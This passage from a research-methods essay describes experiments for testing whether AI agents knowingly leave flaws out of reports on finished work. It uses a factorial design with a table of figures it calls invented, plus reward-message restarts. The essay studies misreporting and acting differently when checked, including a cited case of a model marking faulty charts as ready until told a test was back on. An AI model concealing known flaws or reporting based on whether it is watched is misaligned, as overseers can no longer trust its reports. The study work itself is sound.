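A researcher can also vary the three features that usually change together when a user asks about finished work. Suppose an agent has written a program with a known flaw. The researcher saves the conversation and restarts it under every combination of these options:

- The model answers at once, or can first write up to 8,000 tokens of reasoning.
- The finished program is in the context, or a note of similar length replaces it.
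- The researcher asks for a description of the work, or for a description and a list of any flaws.

The rest of the conversation stays the same, including the agent's original reasoning. The table shows how often the model would name the known flaw, using invented numbers. The fourth column assumes the flaw is subtle and the model did not notice it while working. The last column assumes the model noted the flaw in its reasoning but left it out of its report.

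| Reasoning before the answer | Program visible | Asked for flaws | Worked out at review | Noticed earlier and left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 0% | 5% |
| None | No | Yes | 5% | 75% |
| None | Yes | No | 5% | 5% |
| None | Yes | Yes | 20% | 80% |
| Up to 8,000 tokens | No | No | 0% | 5% |
| Up to 8,000 tokens | No | Yes | 5% | 80% |
| Up to 8,000 tokens | Yes | No | 25% | 5% |
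| Up to 8,000 tokens | Yes | Yes | 60% | 85% |

The researcher measures each feature's effect by subtracting the average of the four conditions without it from the average of the four with it. If the model works out the flaw at review, extra reasoning adds 15 percentage points, seeing the program adds 25 and asking for flaws adds 15. If the model noticed the flaw earlier, extra reasoning and seeing the program each add only 2.5 points, while asking for flaws adds 75.

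In the new-inference pattern, when the researcher asks for flaws, extra reasoning adds 40 points if the program is visible and nothing if it isn't, because the model needs something to inspect. The averages don't show this difference. A researcher who varied only the amount of reasoning, with the program hidden, could wrongly conclude that extra reasoning doesn't matter.

The pattern in the last column is weaker evidence of withheld knowledge than it looks. An agent that opened only one of 240 proofs could see this in its record when asked, without extra reasoning or the finished report, so it would show the same pattern even if it had never thought about the other 239 before. The design therefore works best on flaws that a fresh copy of the model cannot find at a glance. If a model names such a flaw immediately, without seeing the program, it is probably relying on something from the original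 run.

Rerunning all eight conditions without the original reasoning would test this. If the model named the flaw far less often, it had probably been repeating or building on a note in its reasoning. If the rate stayed the same, the model could find the flaw without it. Outside researchers often can't read the reasoning of commercial models, but they can still compare the answers given with and without it.

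The approval-seeking reading is consistent with two patterns of results. If training taught the model to hide flaws it recognises, the results should resemble the last column. If training taught it never to look for flaws, they should resemble the column for new inference, because the model starts looking only when someone asks. The design therefore tests whether the model recognised the flaw earlier, but cannot show what training did.

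Asking a model for flaws can also lead it to report flaws that its work doesn't have, so every condition needs a control in which the work is sound. A good control is the same program with the known flaw repaired. If the model often names the same flaw in the repaired version too, it is probably guessing a common kind of mistake.

The researcher also needs enough runs. By the usual statistical standards, about 20 runs per condition can distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 60%, but distinguishing 80% from 85% takes about 900. The withheld-knowledge pattern consists largely of small or absent effects, so a study with too few runs could miss a real effect of reasoning and mistake new inference for withheld knowledge.

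Some commercial models do not support the full design. Developers cannot turn off reasoning on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though they can on smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra. Hiding the program is also difficult. On Anthropic's newest models, changing an earlier message invalidates the reasoning that follows it, so the interface may reject the request or drop that reasoning. Open-weight models are more practical, although their reporting may differ.

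Several experiments have varied parts of the design. Shen and colleagues changed the reasoning effort, Jin and Chen changed the request, and Zhang, Press and colleagues changed both the visible text and the question. Combining these changes in a test of a model reviewing its own work would show whether their effects depend on one another.

### Changing only the reward for disclosure

The eight conditions do not show whether the model's original silence depended on approval. To test this, a researcher could save an agent's run just before it writes its closing report and restart it many times from that point. Half of the restarts would include the message "Flaws you disclose will lower your score," and the other half would include "Flaws you disclose will not lower your score." Both messages mention flaws, so any difference in disclosure should come from the stated reward and not from a reminder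 to look for problems.

Suppose the agent discloses a known flaw in 25% of reports under the first message and 60% under the second. Its reporting is sensitive to incentives, as the approval-seeking reading predicts, but this doesn't prove that it had recognised the flaw before it read the message. It may have had no reason to search for flaws when disclosure had a downside, and found this one by new inference when disclosure had none. Or it may have had the same weak evidence of a flaw in both cases, but required less evidence to report it under the second message.

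Promising a reward can also change what a model represents internally. Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In another version, he promised them a reward for thinking about the word. Both prompts strengthened the internal representation of the word by a similar amount. Promising a reward for disclosure might likewise strengthen a model's representation of possible flaws, so even a probe that detected a flaw after the promise would not show that the model had recognised it before.

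Further comparisons can narrow down the explanation. If the agent also reports more flaws in sound work when disclosure carries no penalty, it has become readier to report flaws in general. If the gap disappears when the agent must report without reasoning first, the reward probably works by prompting it to search for flaws. The clearest evidence of withheld knowledge would come from restarts in which disclosure lowers the score. If the agent names the flaw in its reasoning there, mentions the lost score and omits the flaw from its report, it recognised the flaw and acted on that knowledge.

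Even if the message made no difference, training may still have taught the agent to write confident reports whatever its current instructions say about scoring. To test this, developers would have to train two copies from the same starting point and penalize disclosure in only one. The comparison of a model before and after confession training is a partial version of this test, but the training may also have improved the model's ability to find flaws.

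In the experiment closest to this test, DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped marking faulty charts as ready once a message told it that an automatic test was back on. The experiment combined evidence that the model had recognized the faults earlier with a change in incentives, although the message changed the chance of detection rather than the reward for disclosure.
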